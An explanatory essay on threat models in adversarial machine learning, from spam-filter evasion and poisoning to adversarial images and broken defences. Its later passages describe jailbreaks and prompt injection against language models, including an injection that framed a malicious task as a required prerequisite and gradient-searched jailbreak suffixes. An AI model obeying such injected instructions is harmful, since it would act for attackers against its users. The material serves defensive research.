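# Likely or worst-case attackers: choosing what to defend machine learning systems against

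## What a threat model is and why the choice of attacker matters

Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Email providers use them to separate spam from ordinary mail, and security firms use them to spot malicious software. Most people now know them as chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text). People attack all of these systems. A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, and a chatbot user coaxes out instructions that the developer trained the model to withhold. The field of adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them.

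No defender can stop every attack, and most defences cost money, reduce accuracy or make the system less convenient to use, so defenders have to choose which attackers to plan for. Many researchers plan for the strongest attacker, who knows the defence and adapts to it, and they give little credit to a defence that this attacker can beat. Others would focus on attacks that real people are likely to make, or on securing the system around the model.

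Both camps state their assumptions in a threat model, a description of the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker that a system is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, the claim that a model is robust is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's stored parameters. A precise threat model can still be a poor one, because the attacker it describes is hypothetical and, as the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out, may have no bearing on real attackers.

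### The parts of a threat model

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, then derives the strategy a rational attacker with those properties would follow.

A spammer usually wants people to see an advertisement, but in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues also consider a company that wants a rival's bid for a contract to land unread in the customer's spam folder. Researchers call it a violation of integrity when the filter lets the spammer's advertisement through, and a violation of availability when it blocks legitimate mail such as the rival's bid. Another attacker might want private information about the filter or its users.

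Knowledge covers the messages the filter learned from, the words it looks at, its learning algorithm, the weight it gives each word, and any verdicts the attacker can observe by sending test messages. Capability is what the attacker can alter. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) counts the ability to read the training data as knowledge and the ability to change it as a capability. A spammer can rewrite spam but cannot change other people's emails, and the rewritten spam still has to sell something.

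The attacker's strategy follows from the other parts of the threat model. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, adds a constant, and passes the message if the total is below zero. Let "lottery" weigh +3, "free" +1 and "meeting" −2, with a constant of −1. A message containing "lottery" and "free" scores 3 and goes to the spam folder. A spammer who knows the weights and may change one word will misspell "lottery", since that word affects the score most, but this only lowers the score to 0, which is not enough to pass. With two changes, the spammer can also insert "meeting", which lowers the score to −2, and the message passes. In general, the spammer works through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, hiding words with positive weights and adding words with negative weights until the permitted changes run out.

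*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* ran this attack on real email. It trained eight filters on 10,000 messages, using two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew everything about each filter. All the spam got through once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter. The eight filters performed almost identically on ordinary mail, so a designer who tested only on that could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and a logistic regression filter with the 20,000-word vocabulary clearly beat the rest at every strength of attack.

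That result holds for a spammer who edits words. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text-only filters could not detect it. A threat model that only limits how many words a spammer can change does not cover this attack.

### Types of attack and levels of access

Rewording spam is an evasion attack, in which the attacker designs an input that makes the model err, without changing the model. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The best-known adversarial examples are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, but larger changes also count.

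In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to make the model learn the wrong patterns. Nelson and colleagues did this to SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, by sending emails that contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treated words common in normal correspondence as signs of spam. Adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. Attackers also try this outside the laboratory. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

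Language models brought two more attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. Papers draw the line between the two differently. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines prompt injection broadly enough that a jailbreak can be one form of it, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for instructions in outside content. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer, and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the user, perhaps to steal private data or send emails in the user's name.

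Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. White-box access means full knowledge of its internals, and black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call everything in between "gray-box", such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box access is harder to get but still plausible. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) note in *SoK* that companies put compressed models on smartphones, where a skilled owner may be able to extract them.

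Attackers who know more can generally attack more efficiently. To write the dictionary emails, the attacker needed to know only the victim's language. To block one particular message, Nelson and colleagues instead filled their emails with words they expected it to contain. Even when the simulated attacker guessed only 30% of those words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages, though this took 300 attack emails.

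An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the particular defence it has to beat. An attacker may know how a defence works and still have only black-box access, without seeing the model's internals. Prompt sandwiching, for example, is a defence that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Against a fixed list of known injections, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1%. They then searched for injections that worked against this defence, and the success rate rose above 95%. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request, so repeating the request no longer helped. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should always assume that the attacker knows the defence, even when the model stays hidden. They allow small secrets, such as a cryptographic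 key, if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Defending against the worst case can mean any of three things. One is defending against the worst input within an allowed set, largely regardless of what the attacker wants. For images, the set often contains every picture that differs from the original by no more than a small amount at each pixel, and the defender asks whether any of them fools the model.

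"Worst-case" can also refer to the attacker with the most knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues use it this way when they write that the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test systems against "worst-case adversaries". Biggio and Roli also call it a "worst-case evaluation" when the attacker knows everything about the system.

"Worst-case attacker" can also mean the attacker with the most resources and the most harmful goal. Nasr and colleagues grant their attackers large amounts of computing power at every level of access, even when the attacker sees only the model's output text. They want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, so they count it as broken even if the attack takes a cluster of processors 24 hours. An attacker with large resources may still have a harmless goal. For one of the defences they tested, success meant getting the model to print a set phrase such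 as "HACKED!", which would hurt nobody.

A design can assume one of these without the others, and most do. The spammer with perfect knowledge made the best possible edits, but could make only a limited number of them and only wanted to advertise. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* also tested an access-control system that checks both face and fingerprint. The impostor did not know how the system combined the two scores, but could produce a flawless fake of one trait. At a setting where the system would normally admit one impostor in 1,000, a perfect fake face got in 10% of the time and a perfect fake fingerprint about 70%. The paper acknowledges that assuming flawless fakes may be too pessimistic. For language models, the jailbreak review *SoK* (2026) includes attackers who can see every parameter, but excludes any who can retrain the model or write the opening words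 of its answer. Each of these tests is worst-case in some respect, and passing one is weak evidence about the others.

### Two criteria for choosing a defence

Once the defender has a list of possible attacks, there are two standard ways to choose between defences. Write $\ell(d,a)$ for the loss that attack $a$ causes when defence $d$ is in place, and $p(a)$ for the probability of that attack. The expected-loss criterion picks the defence that minimises

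$$\sum_a p(a)\,\ell(d,a),$$

the average loss over the attacks thought likely. The minimax criterion picks the defence that minimises

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ell(d,a),$$

the largest loss that any attacker in the allowed set $\mathcal{A}$ can cause. Probabilities do not appear in it, which is an attraction for anyone who cannot estimate them and a flaw for anyone who can.

In machine learning the best-known use of the minimax idea is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it this form:

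$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from the set $S$ of changes that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $w$ stands for the model's parameters, which training adjusts. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, the distribution of ordinary inputs. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on each input, and in the outer minimum, the defender finds the parameters that make the average of those losses as low as possible.

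The inner maximum is usually impossible to compute exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their procedure finds a direction that raises the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the input back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. Training then adjusts the model's parameters on the resulting input. To check whether the procedure was missing much worse attacks, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that attacks using this kind of search would not find much worse inputs, but it does not rule out that rare ones exist.

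Despite its name, the min-max formula mixes the two criteria. It takes the maximum only over changes to a given input, then averages over inputs according to how often they occur, so severe damage to a rare kind of input may barely change the result. It also has no term for the probability of attack, so it treats every input as attacked, however few attackers there are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but conservative. It proposes a standard in between, which requires a model to withstand changes with high probability rather than in every case.

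The two criteria can lead to different choices of defense. Suppose that of every 100 attempts on a system, 99 use attack A, from which the defender loses 1 unit each time, and one uses attack B, from which the defender loses 50. The defender has enough money to block only one of the two attacks completely.

| Choice | Expected loss per attempt | Largest remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Block neither | 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49 | 50 |
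| Block A | 0.50 | 50 |
| Block B | 0.99 | 1 |

The arithmetic is correct under both criteria, but they lead to different choices. Minimizing expected loss means blocking A, which leaves an expected loss of 0.50 per attempt instead of 0.99. Under the minimax criterion, the defender blocks B, because the largest remaining loss is then 1.

If B's share rises from one attempt in 100 to two, blocking A leaves an expected loss of 1.00 and blocking B leaves 0.98, so the expected-loss criterion switches to blocking B. A defender who uses it therefore needs to know the frequency of a rare attack quite accurately. The minimax answer would be the same even if B came once in a million attempts, but it depends heavily on which attacks the threat model includes. If the threat model includes an attack C that causes a loss of 1,000 and that the defender cannot block with the available money, the largest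 remaining loss is 1,000 whatever the defender does, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer either choice. All of these calculations assume that an attacker who finds A blocked gives up and does not turn to B.

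## How research came to assume the strongest attacker

The idea of an all-powerful adversary came into machine learning through the theory of faulty data. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, in which the learner has to succeed whatever distribution the examples come from. A year later he extended it to allow for errors in the examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li worked out how many errors a learner can tolerate.

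In Kearns and Li's model, whenever the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed chance that an adversary supplies it. The adversary has unlimited computing power, knows the rule the learner is trying to find and can see the learner's internal state. But Kearns and Li were thinking of errors from an occasionally faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. Valiant had assumed nothing about where the examples came from, and they did not want to lose that generality by assuming that errors took a convenient form. Failing hardware, in particular, can mangle data unpredictably, and an algorithm that can handle the worst possible errors can handle whatever the hardware does. They assumed the worst for this mathematical reason, not because anyone had observed an attack.

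Allowing for any possible adversary limits how accurate a learner can be guaranteed to be. Kearns and Li proved that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the adversary controls a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the examples. For example, suppose the learner must choose between two rules that disagree about only one kind of message, which makes up 10% of genuine mail. Of 1,100 training examples, 1,000 are genuine, and 100 of those are messages of the disputed kind with the correct label. The adversary controls the other 100 examples, about 9% of the total, and fills them with messages of the same kind and the opposite label. The learner then has equal evidence for both rules and can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify 10% of genuine mail.

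Random errors do much less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), a sign that theorists still study the malicious model, contrasts that model with "benign" noise, such as each label flipping with a fixed probability below one half. Many efficient algorithms can cope with benign noise. With enough data, a learner aiming for 90% accuracy can therefore tolerate nearly half its labels being wrong at random, but only about one example in eleven being corrupted by an adversary.

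### Spammers with costs and limited knowledge

Research on spam filters started from what spammers were doing. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, noted that simple filters had worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers adjusted the filters, and spammers found new tricks. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which both sides have costs.

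In their experiments the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and paid 1 unit for each word added, so it was never worth adding more than 20 words. The filter gained 1 unit for each correct decision, lost 1 for letting a spam message through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. Let $x$ be the spam message as first written, $x^*$ the cheapest altered version that the filter would pass, $W(x,x^*)$ the cost of the alterations and $\Delta U$ the gain from getting through. If the filter would catch $x$, the spammer sends

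$$A(x)=\begin{cases}x^{*} & \text{if } W(x,x^{*})<\Delta U\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In words, a spammer will not alter a message so much that it stops being worth sending. The improved filter uses this rule in reverse. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}).$$

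An innocent-looking message now counts as suspicious if it is just what a disguised spam message would look like.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer did nothing, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one 164. These are large gains, but the improved filter was tested against the spammer it had been designed for, with the same costs and the same permitted changes to messages.

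Dalvi and colleagues based the spammer's goal, tricks and reluctance to spoil the message on observation, but not the spammer's knowledge. They assumed that each side knew everything about the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's probabilities. They called this standard in game theory and unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. The usual solution in game theory is an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. This requires both sides to play optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic in our case". They mostly studied one move by each side. When they let the game continue, it never settled. Innocent words stopped working once spammers had used them heavily, then became useful again after spammers had dropped them.

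Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge and asked what a spammer could learn by experiment. Their attacker opens an email account behind the filter, sends it test messages and sees which ones arrive. The attack starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it passes, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the filter's decision changes. The last word changed therefore matters to the filter, and the message is now close to the filter's borderline, so the attacker can use it to test other words. To disguise spam with few changes, the attacker then starts from a message that passes, undoes every unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever one is enough. Lowd and Meek proved that, for common filters that add up word weights, the disguise found this way never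 uses more than twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker worked from ordinary English word lists. With a list of 1,000 common words, the attacker typically needed 12 changes and about 10,000 test messages against one filter, and 34 changes and about 25,000 test messages against the other. More than half the time, the result was within 17% of the best disguise that a spammer with perfect knowledge could have found. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not get started because it never found a first word that mattered. Ten thousand test messages is a lot of email, although Lowd and Meek expected a spammer with some knowledge of filters to need far fewer.

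The experiment was meant to challenge the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge, but its results partly support that assumption. If an attacker who knows little can do nearly as well as one who knows everything, a designer loses little accuracy by assuming the attacker knows everything, and the calculations are much simpler. This holds only when the attacker can send many queries to an unchanging filter, and Lowd and Meek left open what would happen if the operator retrained the filter often.

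### Security principles and worst-case mathematics

Security researchers had another reason to assume a knowledgeable attacker. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks by whether the attacker tampers with training, whether the attacker wants one particular error or any error, and whether the attack violates integrity or availability. The classification covered attacks that nobody had yet reported. Barreno and colleagues treated the learning algorithm as public knowledge, which they called "standard security practice". They also warned that testing a system against one particular attack would only start an arms race, as attackers moved on to attacks that the test had left out.

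They also showed what a very strong attacker is good for in theory. Imagine a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around past network traffic, centred on the average, and raises an alarm about anything outside it. The detector regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a certain intrusion can keep sending traffic that lies just inside the sphere, on the side nearest the intrusion, and so drag the average in that direction. Barreno and colleagues let the attacker know everything and supply all the new data. If the detector starts with $N$ ordinary data points, moving the sphere by $D$ times its radius takes at least

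$$N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

attack points. With 1,000 ordinary points, a move of two radii takes about 6,400 attack points and a move of five radii more than 147,000. A weaker attacker would need at least as many, so a single calculation covers every attacker who uses this method. The detector was a deliberately simple one, and few real systems allow such a calculation.

Five years later, some of the same researchers were more cautious. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) invoked Kerckhoffs's principle, as the later American standards document did. This is a rule from cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They generally assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm, but warned that also giving the attacker all the data may be "overly pessimistic". They preferred to vary the attacker's knowledge and measure the difference.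 On a system for spotting attacks in network traffic, they compared attackers who knew nothing about the traffic, attackers who could see it at one entry point, and attackers who knew all of it, including future traffic. Nobody could know future traffic, and they included the last case only to find the limits of the attack. When an attacker who could see one entry point added enough traffic during training to raise average volumes by 10%, the share of later attacks that went undetected rose from under 4% to 28%.

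They acknowledged that known attacks on working spam filters mostly reworded messages, but they chose to study poisoning because they found it "more compelling". They then considered what a poisoner could realistically do. They reasoned that users of a personal filter were unlikely to label spam as legitimate on purpose, so they designed attacks that relied on users labelling strange emails as spam. They added that webmail was different, because many of its users might be malicious. Gmail faced this kind of attack in 2017 and 2018, when it received mass reports of spam as "not spam".

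Meanwhile the mathematical tradition had produced a worst-case method for training. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, wanted classifiers that still worked when some input features disappeared, as when pixels in a camera fail or spammers stop using a telltale word. A designer could train for random deletions, but real deletions might follow some other pattern. Globerson and Roweis avoided the problem by assuming that an adversary deletes the $K$ features whose loss hurts most, choosing them separately for each example. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, their classifier minimises

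$$\sum_i \max_{\alpha_i}\big[\,1-y_i\,w\cdot(x_i\circ(1-\alpha_i))\,\big]_+$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $y_i$ is the correct label of example $x_i$ (+1 or −1), and $\alpha_i$ marks the $K$ deleted features, which the product $\circ$ sets to zero. The bracket with a plus sign counts negative values as zero. The inner maximum is easy to compute, because the worst features to lose are simply the $K$ that contribute most to the correct answer. Applied to handwritten digits, the imaginary adversary removed 50 pixels from a five so as to make it look like a three. Mądry and colleagues would later use the same min-max structure for deep networks. Globerson and Roweis chose it because they did not know how features would disappear and because the resulting problem was one that standard software could solve.

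Biggio, Fumera and Roli, at the University of Cagliari, brought the security and mathematical approaches together. They distinguished reactive defence, in which designers respond to attacks that have occurred, from proactive defence, in which designers imagine attacks before releasing a system. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) set out the proactive steps: model the adversary, simulate an attack, measure its impact, and develop a countermeasure if the impact matters. Their standard example of reactive defence was the response to spam sent as images. Defenders used signatures of known images and software that read the text inside them. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, and defenders had to develop another kind of detector.

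Designers can defend a system proactively without assuming the strongest attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* argues that because designers cannot predict which attacks will come, they should simulate a range of realistic ones and make only modest assumptions about what stays secret. According to the paper, this should slow the arms race, though not necessarily end it, because each new attack would take more effort to find. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Pattern recognition systems under attack*, recommended combining reactive and proactive defence. But strong assumptions were convenient in practice. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker can see the training data, which it describes as generally unrealistic, because this assumption allows a worst-case analysis.

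Work on malware detection then strengthened the case for attacks tailored to the defence. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. According to Biggio and Roli, the pair's most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the files, and the pair suggested that the detector was hard to fool because it combined features in a complicated, nonlinear way. Biggio and his colleagues suspected that the attack was badly suited to such a detector. They used the gradient, which shows how the detector's score responds to a small change in each feature, to adjust the input until the detector classified it as legitimate. This defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that detectors like their own were vulnerable, which meant that the low success rate in their original test had reflected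 a weak attack.

### Small changes to images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the best-known discovery of that year, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They were not studying security but trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They took a correctly classified photograph and searched for the smallest change that would make the network label it differently. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object. Instead, it produced images that looked the same as the originals to a person. Other networks with different designs or training data also misclassified many of these images.

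The result was hard to believe because the networks were otherwise very accurate. Papernot and colleagues explain that accuracy on test data is an average over the inputs that normally occur, so a model can score very well and still be wrong about many inputs that almost never appear in ordinary data but that a search can find.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes can alter a model's output because the model has so many inputs. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the attacker shifts each pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Each shift is invisible, but a photograph may have 150,000 colour values, and the effects of the shifts add up. This attacker changes every pixel slightly,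 unlike the spammer in the earlier example, who changed a few words completely.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss gives the direction for each pixel, so one calculation is enough to make the attack:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\big).$$

In their most famous example, the network classified a photograph of a panda correctly with 58% confidence, but after the change it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The attack also gave one network an error rate of 89% on handwritten digits, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and each pixel could change by at most 0.25. Training a network on such attacks reduced the error rate to 18%.

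The limit $\varepsilon$ was justified by the precision of image files, which usually store each colour value in 8 bits and discard finer differences. A classifier ought to ignore changes of about that size. The limit of 0.25 for digits was far larger, but still left them readable. Both limits stood in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing, which nobody could write as a formula. No one had reported an attacker who needed to work within such a limit. In malware research, the limits came from the attacker's task. The program had to keep working, so the attacker could add instructions that never ran but could not delete the harmful ones.

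Biggio and Roli complain that many newcomers dated the whole field from this work and rediscovered methods that spam and malware researchers had already used, such as attacking a substitute model when the real one is hidden. Their own papers were among those overlooked, so they have a stake in the claim, but the dates support it. Papernot and colleagues, who had no such stake, also found the work scattered across several research communities with no common vocabulary. More importantly, Biggio and Roli criticize the goal of finding the smallest change that fools a model. That change shows how sensitive the model is, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and will make as large a change as the situation permits to be confident of success. They would therefore plot a model's performance against attacks of increasing strength, instead of reporting only the smallest change that works.

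### How the toy problem became a benchmark

Mądry and colleagues (2017) gave the toy problem its standard form. Their main experiments limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, and to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They tested their networks against attackers who knew every parameter. Under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was about 89% on the digits and 46% on the photographs.

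They then invited other researchers to find better attacks. They published the training code but at first kept the networks' parameters secret, to see how well outsiders could attack without them. They later released the parameters, and they listed the most successful attacks on a public scoreboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) followed with *RobustBench*, which ranked defences under a standard set of attacks and used the same limit of 8 for CIFAR-10.

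Many researchers joined in because the work was easy to start and the results were easy to compare. The data were free and the images small. Software for training networks already computed gradients, so an attack took a few lines of code. Researchers did not need access to a company's email or an estimate of a spammer's profits. They could compare their work with everyone else's by a single percentage, and could publish a defence that raised it or an attack that lowered it again. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the previous two years.

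The way defences are scored also led researchers to assume the strongest attacker. A defence's true score is its accuracy under the best attack within the limit, so a researcher who tries only a weak attack reports too high a number. After other researchers broke a series of published defences with stronger attacks, a credible test normally had to give the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence. This requirement rests on a security principle and on experience with bad tests. The limit on each pixel, which kept the attacker from doing anything a person might notice, was instead chosen for convenience, and Gilmer and others objected in 2018 that few real attackers would have to respect it.

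### Attacks on language models

Text cannot be changed invisibly. Readers notice a swapped word, and adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Researchers instead tried changes such as misspellings and synonyms, which Dalvi and colleagues had already used in 2004. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to passages that computers had to answer questions about. The sentence did not change the correct answer or mislead people, but the average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. These tests still started with an ordinary input and a known correct answer, and measured whether a harmless change would make the model wrong.

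A person jailbreaking a chatbot writes the whole prompt instead of altering an existing input, so there is no original for the prompt to resemble, and success means getting forbidden help instead of a wrong label. Observed attacks again came before the research. Soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, users were trading prompts that told it to play a character without rules. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, then adapted the gradient methods from image research. Their program added a string of text to a forbidden request and kept replacing parts of it to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The strings looked like gibberish, and some found using openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots. Their length was fixed only to keep the computation manageable, and anyone reading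 the prompt would have seen them.

Researchers still assume that the attacker knows the defence, since the security argument for that assumption applies to text as much as to images. But they have not agreed on a limit for text to replace the limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel, so the worst case is hard to define. Two teams that both say they tested a chatbot against the strongest attacker may have allowed different prompt lengths, numbers of attempts and amounts of computing power, and may disagree about which answers count as harmful.

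## The case for designing against the strongest attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Many people have to know the system to use it, and replacing it is slow and expensive, but an army can change a leaked key quickly. Security engineers have extended Kerckhoffs's principle from ciphers to systems in general, and they call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity".

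In machine learning it can be hard to tell whether a secret is more like a key or more like a design. Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets that a defender can replace and an attacker cannot extract. For example, they accept a defence that draws fresh random noise for every input, because an attacker who knows exactly how it draws the noise still cannot predict the next draw. They reject a defence that adds one fixed list of secret numbers to every output, because an attacker who knows roughly what the model would normally output can subtract that from the actual output to recover the secret.

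Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the attacker knows. People who plan for the strongest attacker also rely on a point of logic about what the attacker can do. If every attack open to a weak attacker is also open to a strong one, then for any defence $d$

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{weak}}}\ell(d,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{strong}}}\ell(d,a),$$

where $\ell(d,a)$ is again the loss that attack $a$ causes. A defender who has limited the damage from the strong attacker has therefore limited the damage from every weaker one, without having to know which of them will turn up.

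Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, define when one attacker's knowledge is stronger than another's. One piece of information dominates another if an attacker who has it can easily compute the other. An attacker with a model's parameters can run it to get its scores, and one with the scores can read off the label, so parameters dominate scores and scores dominate labels. The ordering is partial because some kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge of the model and knowledge of its training data, can't be ranked against each other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also found that attackers without access to the model could make up most of the difference if they knew about its training data or training process. A defender who hides the model may therefore gain less than expected.

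The inequality holds only when the strong attacker can do everything the weak attacker can. An image classifier that withstands every tiny change to the pixels may still fail on a rotated photograph, so experiments are needed to determine how well protection against one kind of attack works against others.

Worst-case claims are also easy to refute. If designers say that no change below a certain size will fool their model, a single counterexample proves them wrong. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the same terms, so an image whose change is larger, or is measured in a different way, may be a useful discovery but does not break the defence. Designers who claim only to stop "realistic" attacks, without describing them, can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

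Then there is the order of play. Designers have to settle on a defence before they release it, and attackers can study it afterwards. In general,

$$\min_d\max_a \ell(d,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\min_d \ell(d,a).$$

The left side is the loss when the attacker chooses after seeing the defence, and the right side is the loss when the defender chooses after seeing the attack. Suppose there are two attacks and two filters, and each filter stops a different attack completely but loses 1 unit to the other. A defender who sees the attack first picks the right filter and loses nothing, but one who has to choose first loses 1 unit because the attacker picks whichever attack the filter misses. Researchers who test a new defence on a list of old attacks are measuring the right side, but users of the defence will incur the loss on the left.

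Carlini and colleagues give another reason, which applies even if nobody attacks. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. If a determined search finds no failure, that is good evidence that accidents will not cause one either.

### Thirty-odd broken defences

These arguments would matter less if ordinary tests gave roughly the right answer. For image classifiers they often gave a badly wrong one.

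In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and bypassed all of them. The designers had hoped that a detector could flag altered images that a classifier mislabeled. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Some of the ten methods failed even against an attacker who did not know the detector existed. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not explaining that they had included this weak attacker only to show how bad those detectors were, and they asked other researchers not to cite the paper as a reason for testing against such an attacker.

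A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences from a leading machine learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven of them relied on what is now usually called gradient masking. Most attacks on images follow the gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the model, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating a direction as if the rounding were not there. New attacks of this general kind broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had proposed held up much better.

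Researchers responded by testing more carefully. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), designers had tried adaptive attacks on almost none of their defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all of them.

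One defence kept only the largest few values in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero, which made the output jump unpredictably and the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 slightly different copies of the input, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, and would have been more robust without the extra defence. A second defence combined several models and four measures of how well an image fitted each label. Its designers had tried to break it by attacking all the parts at once, and failed. Tramèr and colleagues concentrated on the only measure that had much influence. Once they had also got past a step that rejected unusual images, accuracy was 1%.

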